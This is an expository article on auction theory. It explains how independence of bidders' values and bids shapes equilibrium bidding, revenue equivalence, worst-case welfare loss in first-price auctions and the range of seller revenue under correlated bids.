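# Independent and correlated bids in auction theory: when independence can be assumed, and what it costs when it fails

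## Auctions, bidders' values and the baseline model

An auction is a way of selling something by collecting bids under fixed rules that determine who gets the item and who pays what. Sellers use auctions when they do not know what buyers would be willing to pay. Auction theory, a branch of game theory, studies how bidders should bid under given rules and which rules serve the seller best. Most of its models assume that bidders' values are independent, meaning that what the item is worth to one bidder gives no information about what it is worth to another. In the simplest models, their bids are independent too. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but real bidders often violate it because they follow the same fashions, watch the same past prices and sometimes bid through the same software. The effects are easiest to see by comparison with the baseline model, in which values are independent.

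### Formats and values

In a first-price auction each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A second-price auction works the same way, except that the winner pays the second-highest bid. In an English auction the price rises in the open until only one bidder is left. In a Dutch auction the price falls until somebody accepts it. In an all-pay auction the highest bidder wins but every bidder pays its bid, which makes it a reasonable model of a lobbying contest. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2020) gives public contracts and mining leases as typical uses of first-price auctions, and search advertising as a use of second-price auctions.

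Bidders in a Dutch auction face the same problem as bidders in a sealed-bid first-price auction, because they must choose the price at which to stop the clock and learn nothing useful before that moment. An English auction resembles a second-price auction, at least when bidders know what the item is worth to them, because each bidder stays in until the price reaches that bidder's value and the winner pays roughly the second-highest value.

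*Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) distinguishes two reasons why others may not know a bidder's value for an item. They may not know its tastes, such as how much it would enjoy looking at a painting, or it may have information about the item's quality, such as whether the painting is an old master or a copy. If only tastes differ, a bidder who learned a rival's estimate might well change its bid but would not revise its own valuation. Economists call this case private values. If quality is in doubt, learning of a rival's low estimate would suggest to the bidder that the item is worth less. The extreme case is a pure common value, such as an oil tract that holds the same oil whoever drills it. The winner of such an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the oil.

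Bidders' values can be private and still correlated. Two collectors may each know exactly what a painting is worth to them, while a fashion for the painter raises both values. The independent private values (IPV) model excludes this case by assuming that each bidder knows its own value and that this value carries no information about anyone else's. The Academy calls the setting analytically useful but "rare in practice", and inappropriate for anything whose resale value is important.

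### Strategies and equilibrium

In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), William Vickrey described bidding in an auction as a parlour game. Each player draws a card from a deck whose composition everyone knows. The number on the card is the value of the prize to that player. Each player sees only their own card and writes down a bid. The highest bidder receives the difference between their card and their bid, and the others get nothing.

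A strategy in this auction is a rule that assigns a bid to every value a bidder might have. To choose a good strategy, a bidder needs a view about the other bidders' values and strategies. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, every bidder knows the probability distribution from which the values are drawn. Given the others' strategies, no bidder who knows its own value could raise its expected profit by bidding differently.

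Independence enters the model when a bidder uses its own value to form beliefs about its rivals. Hartline (2013), in *Equilibrium*, gives the definition for the general case, in which a bidder updates these beliefs after seeing its own value. If values are independent, the update changes nothing, so a bidder has the same beliefs about its rivals whether its own value is high or low.

### Two bidders with uniform values

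Suppose two bidders compete for one item, and each bidder's value is drawn independently from the numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely. The probability that a given bidder's value is below x is then x.

In the second-price auction, each bidder should bid its value. The rival's bid sets the price, so bidding less cannot lower it and can only lose the item when winning would have been profitable. Bidding more adds wins only when the rival's bid exceeds the bidder's value, and those wins lose money. This argument uses no probabilities, so it holds whatever the rival does and however the two values are related.

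The first-price auction is harder. A bidder who bids its full value gains nothing by winning, so it has to shade its bid, trading a smaller chance of winning for a larger profit. Guess that each bids half its value, and check. If the rival bids half its value, a bid of b wins whenever the rival's value is below 2b, which happens with probability 2b. (No bid above 1/2 makes sense, since 1/2 already wins for certain.) A bidder with value v who bids b therefore expects

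(v − b) × 2b = 2vb − 2b².

The derivative with respect to b is 2v − 4b, which is zero at b = v/2, and the expression curves downwards, so this is a maximum. Bidding half one's value is therefore the best reply to a rival who does the same, which confirms the guess. For a bidder with value 0.8, a bid of 0.4 wins four times in five and earns 0.4 on each win, for an expected profit of 0.32. Bids of 0.3 and 0.5 both have an expected profit of 0.30.

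The check shows only that the two rules form an equilibrium. In *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2017) assume only that both bidders use the same smoothly increasing rule, derive the bid v/2, and note that this is the only equilibrium. Roughgarden (2014) explains in *The Price of Anarchy in First-Price Auctions* that when bidders draw their values independently from one distribution, each bids the expected highest rival value, given that their own value is the highest. Here that is v/2, the average value of a rival whose value is below v.

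The probability 2b depends on the bid but not on the bidder's value. If the values were correlated, a bidder with value 0.8 would have reason to expect a stronger rival than a bidder with value 0.3 would, so the same bid of 0.2 would give them different chances of winning. The chance of winning would then depend on both b and v, and in general the optimum would no longer be v/2.

When two bidders' values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the higher value averages 2/3 and the lower 1/3. In the second-price auction, the winner pays the lower value, so the seller's expected revenue is 1/3. In the first-price auction, the winner pays half the higher value, so expected revenue is also 1/3. For the all-pay auction, Levin derives an equilibrium bid of v²/2 in *Notes on the Revenue Equivalence Theorem*, where v is the bidder's value. This bid averages 1/6, and both bidders pay,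 so expected revenue is again 1/3.

The two formats have the same average price, but their prices in a single auction can differ. With values of 0.9 and 0.8, the price is 0.45 in the first-price auction and 0.8 in the second-price auction. With values of 0.9 and 0.1, the prices are 0.45 and 0.1. Vickrey calculated that with N bidders, the variance of the price in the English auction is 2N/(N − 1) times that in the Dutch auction, or four times when there are two bidders. He also showed that in a first-price auction with N bidders, each bids (N − 1)/N of its value. With ten bidders, each bids nine tenths of its value, and the average price in either format rises to 9/11.

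### Revenue equivalence

The agreement at 1/3 is an instance of the revenue equivalence theorem, and Levin has an argument for it that needs almost no calculation. It covers any auction in which the higher value wins and a bidder with value zero expects no profit. If a bidder with value v submits its equilibrium bid and then finds that the item is worth slightly more to it, v + ε, its expected payment does not change, because the bid is already fixed. It gains an extra ε if it wins, which happens with probability v. Being able to adjust its bid would add a negligible amount, because the original bid was optimal for a value so close to the new one. Expected profit therefore grows at rate v as the value rises, whatever the payment rule, so a bidder with value v expects v²/2. Averaged over all values, that is 1/6 for each bidder, or 1/3 for the two. The higher value is 2/3 on average, so the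 seller's expected revenue is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

Myerson proved a broader version. If values are independent and bidders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average profit, the seller's expected revenue depends only on who gets the item in each possible case and how much profit each bidder expects if its value is the lowest possible. Two auctions that are the same in both respects therefore raise the same revenue on average.

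Symmetry, the condition that all bidders' values come from the same distribution, matters because it leads bidders in a first-price auction to use the same increasing bidding rule. The bidder with the highest value therefore wins, as in a second-price auction. When the distributions differ, bidders bid below their values by different amounts, and the item sometimes goes to someone who doesn't have the highest value. Vickrey analyzed a case where one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the other's is a fixed number that both know. The Dutch auction brought in more than the English when the fixed value was above about 0.43, and less when it was below.

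Revenue equivalence also fails when bidders are risk-averse. Riley and Samuelson showed in *Optimal Auctions* (1981) that risk-averse bidders raise their bids in a first-price auction, to make losing less likely, but still bid their values in a second-price auction, so the first-price auction earns more. A reserve price, the lowest price at which the seller will sell, by contrast changes the amount of revenue but not the equivalence, provided the same bidders stay out under both formats. In the two-bidder example, Riley and Samuelson found that a reserve of 1/2 raises expected revenue from 1/3 to 5/12 in both auctions, even though the item goes unsold a quarter of the time.

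Levin's posted-bid argument depends on independence. If values are correlated, a bidder whose value turns out to be v + ε rather than v also learns something about its rival's value. This changes its chance of winning with the bid already in the mail and, in a second-price auction, the price it should expect to pay. Its profit therefore no longer grows at a rate fixed by the chance of winning alone, and the payment rule starts to matter. The revenue equivalence theorem is in any case an idealisation. The Academy cites laboratory experiments from the early 1980s in which it failed even though the experimenters controlled the private values.

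### Marginal and joint distributions

The marginal distribution of a bidder's value gives the probabilities for that bidder alone, while the joint distribution gives the probabilities for all the bidders' values together. The values are independent when the joint distribution is a product distribution, meaning that it equals the product of the marginals. Myerson called independence "a strong assumption" and illustrated its failure with two bidders whose values are each either 10 or 100. The table compares his correlated case with the independent one.

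| Bidder 1's value | Bidder 2's value | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 100 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 100 | 10 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 100 | 100 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

In both columns, each bidder's value is 10 or 100 with equal probability. The marginal distributions are therefore identical, and observing one bidder alone could not show which column is correct. The columns differ in what a bidder can infer about its rival's value from its own. In the independent column, a bidder with value 100 assigns probability 1/2 to its rival also having 100, and in the correlated column it assigns 2/3.

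### Three meanings of independence

Economists use "independent" to describe values, bids, and bids conditional on some public information. These are different claims, and any one can hold while another fails.

Independent values alone do not guarantee independent bids. Jin and Lu state in *Settling the Efficiency of the First-Price Auction* that if the bidders' strategies are also independent, the bids follow a product distribution. In the baseline example, both bids are independent and uniform between 0 and 1/2. But suppose both bidders watch the same coin toss, and bid half their values on heads and a quarter on tails. Their values are still independent, but their bids are now positively correlated. Vickrey ruled out collusion, communication and signalling before he solved his game.

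The third claim concerns bids once public information is known. For example, two florists might bid at a flower auction where half the days fall before a holiday and half are ordinary. Before a holiday, each florist values a lot at 100 with probability 0.79 and at 10 otherwise; on ordinary days these probabilities are reversed. Within any one day the two values are independent, and so are the bids if each florist bids based only on its own value and the date. Across both kinds of day together, the joint distribution of values matches the correlated column of the table, to within rounding. A researcher who had the bids but not the dates would find them strongly correlated, but the florists know the date, so the independent model fits them on each day.

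All this depends on the bidders knowing the date. In economist Robert Wilson's common-value model, as the Academy presents it, oil companies' estimates are independent given the true amount of oil, but no company knows that amount. Each company therefore has to treat the estimates as positively correlated when it bids.

Bids can therefore be correlated for different reasons, which do not all affect revenue in the same direction. The bidders' values may be correlated, as with the two collectors who follow the same fashion. Bidders with unrelated values may base their bids on a signal they all see, and this arrangement is called a correlated equilibrium if no bidder expects to gain by departing from it. Bidders who adjust their bids after each round may learn from the same history of prices and wins, and Roughgarden and colleagues point out that some standard learning rules lead to correlated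 play. Several bidders may also let one agent or program set all their bids.

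## When independent bids follow from the model, and what they simplify

Two conditions together make bids independent. The bidders' values must be independent, and each bidder must choose its bid using only its own value and, if it randomises, a private draw that nobody else sees. Each bid is then a function of things that belong to one bidder alone, and functions of independent quantities are themselves independent. With two bidders,

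P(bid 1 ≤ x and bid 2 ≤ y) = B₁(x) × B₂(y),

where B₁(x) is the probability that bidder 1 bids x or less. More bidders add more factors. The result does not depend on equilibrium, or even on sensible bidding.

Correlated values, like those of the two collectors, violate the condition on values. The other sources of correlation violate the condition on strategies. A coin toss that both bidders watch affects both bids. A record of past prices that both learn from does too, although the next round's bids may be independent for an observer who knows the record. An agent who bids for several clients can base each client's bid on all their values. Jin and Lu (2022), in *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction*, define a joint strategy this way, as a set of functions that each take all the values and return one bidder's bid. Independent strategies are the special case in which each function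 depends only on its own bidder's value.

### What the product form simplifies

A bidder with value v who bids b in a first-price auction earns v − b if every rival bids less. If bids are independent, bidder 1 facing bidders 2 and 3 therefore expects

(v − b) × B₂(b) × B₃(b).

With independent values, a bidder can calculate its chance of winning from its rivals' marginal distributions, whatever its own value is. With correlated values, it has to condition the joint distribution on its own value and sum over every combination of values its rivals might have. It has to repeat this for each value it might have, as Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues set out in *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (2025). For ten bidders with ten possible values each, the marginals consist of 100 probabilities and the joint distribution of ten billion.

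Setting the derivative of the expected profit to zero and rearranging gives

v = b + 1 / (B₂′(b)/B₂(b) + B₃′(b)/B₃(b)),

where the prime marks a derivative. In the two-bidder uniform example there is one rival, with B(b) = 2b, so B′/B is 1/b and the formula gives v = 2b, as it should. The right-hand side contains only bid distributions, so anyone who knows them can work out which value makes a given bid optimal. Econometricians apply the same formula to recorded bids. In the other direction, from values to bids, there is one such equation for each bidder. Together they form a system of ordinary differential equations, with one unknown bid distribution per bidder.

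Vickrey solved the system for two bidders with different distributions. Suppose Alice's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and Bob's is uniform between 0 and 2. In equilibrium both bid between 0 and 2/3, and the probability that Bob bids b or less is 4b/(4 − 3b²). By the formula, Alice's value is 8b/(4 + 3b²) when she bids b. Alice bids 1/2 when her value is 0.84, and Bob does when his is 1.23. Alice shades her bid less because she faces the stronger rival, so she sometimes wins when Bob values the item more.

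Independence doesn't make every such system easy to solve. Hartline, Hoy and Taggart (2014) note in *Price of Anarchy for Auction Revenue* that economists needed half a century to extend Vickrey's solution to two uniform distributions on arbitrary intervals. Correlation can make matters worse. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that, when values and bids come from finite lists and values may be correlated, it is NP-hard to decide whether an equilibrium without randomised bids exists. NP-hard means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases, and most computer scientists believe there is none. The corresponding question for independent values was still open when they wrote, so the comparison is incomplete. They also found fast approximation methods for affiliated values (a strong form of positive dependence, in which a high value for one bidder makes high values for the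 others more likely), provided there are few bidders or the bidders are interchangeable.

### Where dependence does no harm

A bidder in a first-price auction needs only the distribution of its rivals' highest bid, given what it knows, not the full joint distribution of their bids. Hartline and colleagues reduce the bidder's problem to a single curve that gives the chance of winning at each bid. The expected profit from a bid b is the area of a rectangle whose height is that chance and whose width is v − b, where v is the bidder's value. The bidder chooses the bid that gives the largest rectangle.

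Suppose each of two rivals bids uniformly between 0 and 1/2. If they bid independently, both bids are below b with probability 4b², and a bidder with value 0.6 should bid 0.4. If the rivals always submit the same bid, that probability is 2b, and the best bid is 0.3. The correlation matters here because it changes the distribution of the highest rival bid. But if the identical rivals bid more aggressively, so that their common bid is below b with probability 4b², the bidder faces the same problem as with two independent rivals. A bidder who has tracked the highest rival bid in many similar auctions can therefore ignore how the rivals' bids move together, unless its own value helps predict that highest bid. In that case, it needs a separate distribution of the highest rival bid for each value.

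In a second-price auction, a bidder who knows its own value can always bid that value optimally, whatever the others bid. If everyone does so, the bidder with the highest value wins under any joint distribution, and correlation between values affects only the price. There are other equilibria. For example, a bidder with value 0.1 might bid 1 while the rest, with values up to 1, bid zero. Nobody gains by changing, since outbidding the first bidder would mean paying 1. Economists usually exclude such cases by assuming that nobody bids above its value. *Price of Anarchy of Simple Auctions with Interdependent Values* (Eden, Feldman and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier results showing that, under this assumption, every equilibrium with correlated private values achieves at least 1/2.927, or about 34%, of the best possible welfare.

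The revenue of an all-pay auction is the sum of all the bids, so its average is the sum of the bidders' average bids, however the bids are correlated. If the two bidders in the uniform example always submitted the same bid, with each bid still distributed as before, expected revenue would still be 1/3, but its variance would double. Correlated values could lead bidders to bid differently, however, which would change the averages. In a first-price auction, revenue is the highest bid, and correlation can change its average even when each bidder's distribution of bids stays the same.

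### The price of anarchy

Payments only move money between bidders and seller, so the auction's welfare, or total benefit, is the item's value to the winner. Welfare is highest when the bidder with the highest value wins. In Alice and Bob's first-price auction, the higher of their two values averages 1.083 and the winner's value averages 1.063, so the auction achieves about 98% of the best possible welfare.

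The price of anarchy is the lowest ratio of equilibrium welfare to the best possible welfare, over all numbers of bidders, all value distributions in the class considered and all equilibria. A ratio of 1 means that no welfare is lost. For a first-price auction of one item, the price of anarchy is 1 − 1/e², or about 0.865, if bidders' values are independent, and 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, if they may be correlated. Allowing correlation therefore raises the worst-case loss from 13.5% to 36.8% of the best possible welfare. Some papers report the reciprocal, so 0.632 appears as 1.58.

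### A guarantee that ignores independence

The lower figure comes from an argument that doesn't require solving for the equilibrium. Roughgarden and colleagues begin with a simpler version that guarantees half the best possible welfare. For any combination of values and equilibrium bids, let v be the highest value and p the highest bid. If the bidder with value v switches to bidding v/2 and wins, it earns v/2. If it loses, it earns zero, but p must be at least v/2. Either way, its profit is at least v/2 − p. Any other bidder who switched to bidding half its own value would earn at least zero, because it would never pay more than its value.

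In equilibrium no bidder can gain on average by switching bids, so the bidders' combined profits are on average at least the average of v/2 − p. Welfare is those profits plus the p that the seller receives, so it is on average at least half the average of v.

The guarantee improves if the bidder switches to a random bid instead of v/2. The bidder draws a bid between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v, with probability density 1/(v − b) at each bid b. Higher bids are more likely but earn less when they win, and these effects balance exactly because the profit v − b times the density 1/(v − b) is 1 at every bid. Integrating over the bids above p gives an expected profit of at least (1 − 1/e)v − p, and the rest of the argument holds with 1 − 1/e in place of 1/2.

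*Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2012) turned this into a general method. It calls an auction (λ, μ)-smooth if bidders always have alternative bids that, when each bidder switches alone, earn them in total at least λ times the best possible welfare minus μ times the revenue. The auction's equilibria then achieve at least λ/max(1, μ) of the best possible welfare. A first-price auction is (1 − 1/e, 1)-smooth and an all-pay auction is (1/2, 1)-smooth, so their guarantees are 1 − 1/e and 1/2.

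The argument does not use independence. The inequality about v/2 − p holds for every combination of values and bids, so it also holds on average under any joint distribution. Beliefs matter only when a bidder compares its equilibrium bid with the switch. The switch depends only on the bidder's own value, so a bidder who thinks its rivals' values resemble its own can make the comparison just as well as one who doesn't.

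The method is limited for the same reason. Its bound holds for every joint distribution, so no refinement of the switch could raise it above the worst correlated case, which is exactly 1 − 1/e.

### An auction that loses 37%

Vasilis Syrgkanis published the example in 2014, and Jin and Lu describe a slight variant of it. There are three bidders. The favourite always has value 1, and the other two always share a value. The probability that this shared value is b or less is (1/e)/(1 − b), for b between 0 and 1 − 1/e. The shared value is therefore exactly zero with probability 1/e (about 0.368) and never exceeds 1 − 1/e (about 0.632).

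In one equilibrium, the pair bid their full value and the favourite always bids zero. Each member of the pair knows that the other has the same value and will bid it, so bidding less would lose the item and bidding more would risk paying more than it is worth. If the favourite bids any amount b up to 0.632, it wins with probability (1/e)/(1 − b) and earns 1 − b when it wins, so its expected payoff is 1/e. Higher bids earn less, so no bid does better than zero. The favourite then wins only when the pair's value is also zero and the rules break the tie in its favour.

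The best possible welfare is 1, since the favourite should always win. In this equilibrium the favourite wins with probability 0.368, which contributes 0.368 to expected welfare. The pair win the rest of the time and contribute 1 − 2/e, or about 0.264, which is the average of their shared value over all draws, including those where it is zero. Expected welfare is therefore 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632.

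The favourite's value is independent of the pair's, so the only correlation is within the pair. Because that correlation is perfect, the two compete away all their profit, and a bid of 0.5 comes from a bidder who values the item at only 0.5. The welfare loss depends on this correlation. Suppose instead that the two had independent values, but the higher of their bids had the same distribution as before, so that the favourite was still content to bid zero. The formula that converts bids into values then gives a value of 2 − b for a bid of b. That is more than 1, so the pair would value the item most, and no welfare would be lost when they won.

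### What independence adds

Low-value bidders with independent values will bid hard enough to win only if the favourite sometimes bids too, and then the favourite also wins more often. The worst case under independence is the largest loss possible under that constraint. Smoothness can't determine this loss, and for almost a decade it was known only to within a range. Hoy, Taggart and Wang raised the lower bound on the efficiency ratio to 0.743 in 2018 by adding independence arguments to the smoothness method. An example from Hartline and colleagues, with a ratio of 0.869, gave the upper bound.

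*First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* (Jin and Lu, 2022) closed the gap by searching over bid distributions. Earlier proofs had searched over value distributions and their equilibria, but one set of value distributions can have infinitely many equilibria, usually without a formula for any of them. Since independent values and separate strategies give independent bids, a list of marginal bid distributions describes all the bidding. The formula then recovers the values behind the bids, except at the lowest bid, where the proof records extra information. Each list that passes a consistency check (higher bids must come from higher values) corresponds to exactly one equilibrium. If bids were correlated, the marginals would not be enough to describe the bidding, because many joint distributions can have the same marginals.

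From there the proof changes an arbitrary auction step by step, and no step raises the ratio. It splits the curves that link bids to values into flat pieces and reorders them so that one bidder has the highest value at every bid. It then merges that bidder's pieces until that bidder's value is a single fixed number. Finally, it replaces all the other bidders with infinitely many bidders, each with a negligible chance of winning. This leaves one unknown function, which Jin and Lu find with the calculus of variations.

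In the worst case the favourite again has value 1. It bids zero a quarter of the time and otherwise randomises up to 0.459. With probability 0.541, everyone in the crowd has value zero, and the highest possible value in the crowd is 0.729. A crowd member with that value bids 0.459, whereas in the correlated example a bidder with value 0.632 bid 0.632. The average welfare loss is 1/e², or about 0.135.

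Jin and Lu showed that the ratios of 0.632 and 0.865 apply to the best equilibrium as well as the worst, at least when each bidder sets its own bid without a shared signal. Both examples have equilibria in which the favourite always wins, but a small change to each example removes them. In the correlated example, Jin and Lu let the favourite's value be zero with some tiny probability. The pair then have some chance of winning at every bid, which forces them to bid their full value, and the bad equilibrium becomes the only one. A similar change works for independent values.

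### Nearly independent values and several items

Real values are rarely exactly independent, but the better guarantee does not collapse as soon as they are slightly correlated. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* that the guarantee approaches 1 − 1/e² as the dependence between values shrinks to zero. They measure dependence by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the actual joint distribution and the product of its marginals give to any event. (For Myerson's correlated table of 10s and 100s, this distance is 1/6.) Values need only be nearly independent given the information that all bidders share, so the theorem would cover the florists. But for a given number of bidders, it establishes only that the shortfall disappears in the limit, and it gives no usable figure for a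 distance such as 1/6.

Trivedi and colleagues' second result doesn't require independence. If the second-highest value is always at least a fraction α of the average highest value, the guarantee is 1 − 1/e + α/e. With α at one half, that is 0.82 under any correlation. The three-bidder example doesn't meet this condition because the pair's value is zero more than a third of the time, which leaves the favourite without a serious rival.

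They also simulated auctions in which 110 language models bid for the right to answer prompts. Each model's value was its estimated chance of a correct answer, minus a cost that grew with its size. The auctions achieved 99.2% of the best possible welfare, and 98.8% when the researchers steered the bidding towards bad equilibria. The largest loss among four hand-picked groups was 5.1%, for one strong model against three weak ones. Ordinary cases can therefore be far from the worst one, but it is unclear how much of the efficiency came from weak dependence, since the strongest models also had similar values on many prompts.

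The 37% limit on the loss from correlation applies to a single item with private values. When a seller auctions many items at once, a bidder who wants only one has to decide where to bid, and a good choice depends on which items its rivals want. The standard proof has the bidder invent random rivals and bid for the item it would get in competition with them. This works only if the bidder's own value carries no information about its real rivals' values. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012) contains an example with correlated values in which the ratio of the best possible welfare to equilibrium welfare grows at least in proportion to n^(1/6), where n is proportional to the number of bidders. Eden and colleagues found that large losses can occur even with one item if a bidder's value depends on what its rivals know. In their example, the loss grows in proportion to the number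 of bidders in any auction that awards the item to the bidder with the highest value according to the bidders' own reports. The bidders whose information would reveal the best owner can't win, so they have no reason to report it truthfully.

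## How dependence changes revenue when each bidder's own bid distribution stays the same

A seller may know each bidder's own (marginal) distribution of bids but not the joint distribution. Zhang (2021), in *Correlation-Robust Optimal Auctions*, gives the example of a constantly changing pool of bidders, which leaves the seller with no data on how their values are related. The usual remedy is to assume independence. We can find out how far this assumption can distort a revenue estimate by keeping each bidder's bid distribution fixed and changing only the dependence between bids.

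### Two bidders

In the baseline first-price auction, each of the two bids is uniform between 0 and 1/2. If the bids are comonotone (perfectly positively dependent), they are always equal. If they are perfectly opposed, one bidder bids 1/2 − b whenever the other bids b. In both cases, each bidder's own bids are still uniform between 0 and 1/2.

With equal bids, the seller receives the common bid, which averages 1/4. With opposed bids, the seller receives the higher one, which is uniform between 1/4 and 1/2 and averages 3/8. In the second-price auction, the same bidders bid their full values, which are uniform between 0 and 1, and the seller receives the lower bid.

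| How the bids move together | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Comonotone | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Independent | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Perfectly opposed | 3/8 | 1/4 |

The two formats raise the same revenue only in the middle row, the case that the revenue equivalence theorem covers. An analyst who assumed independence when the bids were comonotone would estimate first-price revenue a third too high and second-price revenue a third too low.

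No other pattern takes revenue outside these ranges. A first-price seller earns t or less only if both bids are at most t. Let F be the chance that a given bid is at most t. The chance that both bids are at most t cannot exceed F, and comonotone bids reach that limit. It is at least 2F − 1, because the chance that at least one bid exceeds t is no more than 2(1 − F). Opposed bids reach this lower limit wherever it is above zero. Independent bids give F², which lies in between. For example, the chance that the seller earns 1/4 or less is 1/2 with comonotone bids, 1/4 with independent bids and zero with opposed bids. Lin, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Optimal transport and risk measurement for order statistics*, prove that comonotone bids are the worst case at every threshold for any number of bidders. They are therefore the worst case for a risk-averse first-price seller as well as a risk-neutral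 one.

### Why the order reverses

With two bidders, the highest and second-highest bids are simply the two bids, so they add up to b₁ + b₂. The average of that sum depends only on the marginals. Whatever a change in dependence adds to the average highest bid, it must take from the average second-highest. The same fact in another form is

highest bid = (b₁ + b₂)/2 + |b₁ − b₂|/2,

and the second-highest bid has a minus sign in place of the plus. A first-price seller profits when the bidders disagree, and a second-price seller loses by it.

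This also gives a formula for normally distributed bids. Suppose the two bids are jointly normal, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and their correlation is ρ. Their difference is then normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)). The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, and half of that is the premium over the mean:

average highest bid = μ + σ√((1 − ρ)/π).

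The average second-highest bid is the same distance below the mean. The table uses a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20.

| Correlation ρ | Average highest bid | Average second-highest bid |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 116.0 | 84.0 |
| −0.5 | 113.8 | 86.2 |
| 0 | 111.3 | 88.7 |
| 0.25 | 109.8 | 90.2 |
| 0.5 | 108.0 | 92.0 |
| 0.9 | 103.6 | 96.4 |
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Because of the square root, weak correlation reduces the premium only slightly. A correlation of 0.1 lowers it by about 5%, which takes 0.6 off a price of 111.3. At a correlation of 0.75 the premium is still half its original size, and nearly a third of the original premium disappears between 0.9 and 1.

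A second-price seller with two bidders can remove the exposure altogether. Zhang has the seller draw a secret reserve price at random, uniformly between zero and the highest possible value. With values between 0 and 1, let v₁ be the higher value and v₂ the lower. The reserve falls below v₂ with probability v₂, and the winner then pays v₂. If it falls between the two values, the winner pays the reserve. Expected revenue is therefore

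v₂² + (v₁² − v₂²)/2 = (v₁² + v₂²)/2.

This revenue is a sum of one term per bidder, so its average depends only on the marginals. For uniform values, the average is 1/3 under every joint distribution. The seller gives up the chance of earning 1/2 on average but avoids the risk of earning only 1/4.

### More than two bidders

With three or more bidders, the average highest and second-highest bids no longer have a fixed sum, because the average of the remaining bids can change too. Both can therefore rise or fall together. If n second-price bids are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the second-highest averages (n − 1)/(n + 1). If the bids are comonotone, it averages 1/2 however many bidders there are. Comonotone bids therefore give the second-price seller more revenue on average than independent bids with two bidders, the same with three, and less with four or more.

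If all bidders always bid the same amount, the price in a second-price auction is that shared bid, however many bidders there are. With two bidders, this gives the seller the highest expected revenue, because the price is the lower of the two bids. But ten independent bidders usually include at least two who bid high, and the seller loses this advantage if all ten always bid the same amount.

The turning point of three bidders applies to symmetric distributions, because the second-highest of three bids is the middle one, and the middle of three independent draws from a symmetric distribution has the same mean as the distribution. When high bids are rare, the turning point is higher. If each bidder bids 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, the second-highest bid averages 0.1 when bids are comonotone. When bids are independent, it averages 0.081 with five bidders and 0.114 with six.

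Suppose bids are jointly normal and every pair of bidders has the same positive correlation ρ. Each bid is then the sum of a part common to all bidders and an independent part of its own. The common part moves all the bids together, so the gaps between them depend only on the individual parts, whose standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) times that of the whole bid. Correlation therefore multiplies the distance of the expected highest and second-highest bids from the mean by √(1 − ρ). With ten bidders, a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, these two bids average 130.8 and 120.0 under independence, and 121.8 and 114.2 at a correlation of 0.5. With two bidders, the expected second-highest bid is below the mean, so correlation raises it.

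Perfect opposition has no direct counterpart for larger groups, because if bidder 1's bids always move against those of bidders 2 and 3, then the bids of 2 and 3 move together. Lin and colleagues replace it with a weaker condition, under which no two bidders make their highest bids at the same time. In one such arrangement, one of n bidders, chosen at random, draws a bid from the top 1/n of its distribution, and the others draw from the rest. Each bidder's own distribution is unchanged, and the average highest bid is as large as possible, equal to the average of the top 1/n of the distribution. For bids uniform between 0 and 1, that is 1 − 1/(2n).

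If the other n − 1 bidders all submit the same bid, the highest bid is unaffected, but the second-highest falls to its lowest possible average, (n − 1)/(2n). One leader ahead of tied rivals is the best case for a first-price seller and the worst for a second-price seller. Each bidder's own distribution fixes how often that bidder bids high, and in this pattern as many of the high bids as possible come from the leader, whose bid does not set the price. Zhang finds the same pattern in the worst case for second-price auctions with a random reserve. Second-price revenue is highest when two randomly chosen bidders submit the same bid from the top 2/n of the distribution. The table gives the average second-highest bid for bids uniform between 0 and 1.

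| Bidders | Lowest possible | Comonotone | Independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.818 | 0.900 |

In a first-price auction with ten bidders who each bid nine tenths of their value, revenue is 0.45 if the bids are comonotone, 0.818 if they are independent, and at most 0.855 under any form of dependence. An estimate that assumes independence can therefore overstate revenue by much more than it can understate it.

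All these cases assume that the bidders have the same bid distribution. If they do not, there may be no single worst pattern of dependence for a second-price seller. Lin and colleagues give an example with three bidders. Making a price of 1 or less as likely as possible requires bidders 2 and 3 to bid low together some of the time, while making a price of 2 or less as likely as possible requires that they never both bid 2 or less.

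### The correlation gap

Assuming independence might look less harmful with uniform bids than with other distributions. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2009), in *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization*, define the correlation gap to measure how far the assumption can go wrong in general. The gap is the largest expected value a quantity can have under any joint distribution with given marginals, divided by its expected value under the product distribution with the same marginals. They propose it as a guide to how much it is worth spending to learn about correlations.

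Their example also applies to an auction with n bidders, each of whom values the item at 1 with probability 1/n and at 0 otherwise. With ten bidders, the expected highest value is 1 if exactly one bidder has the high value each time. If the values are independent, all ten are zero with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, so the expected highest value is about 0.651. If the values are comonotone, all ten are equal, and it is 0.1. As n grows, the independent figure falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, so the ratio between the exactly-one case and the independent case rises towards e/(e − 1), or about 1.58.

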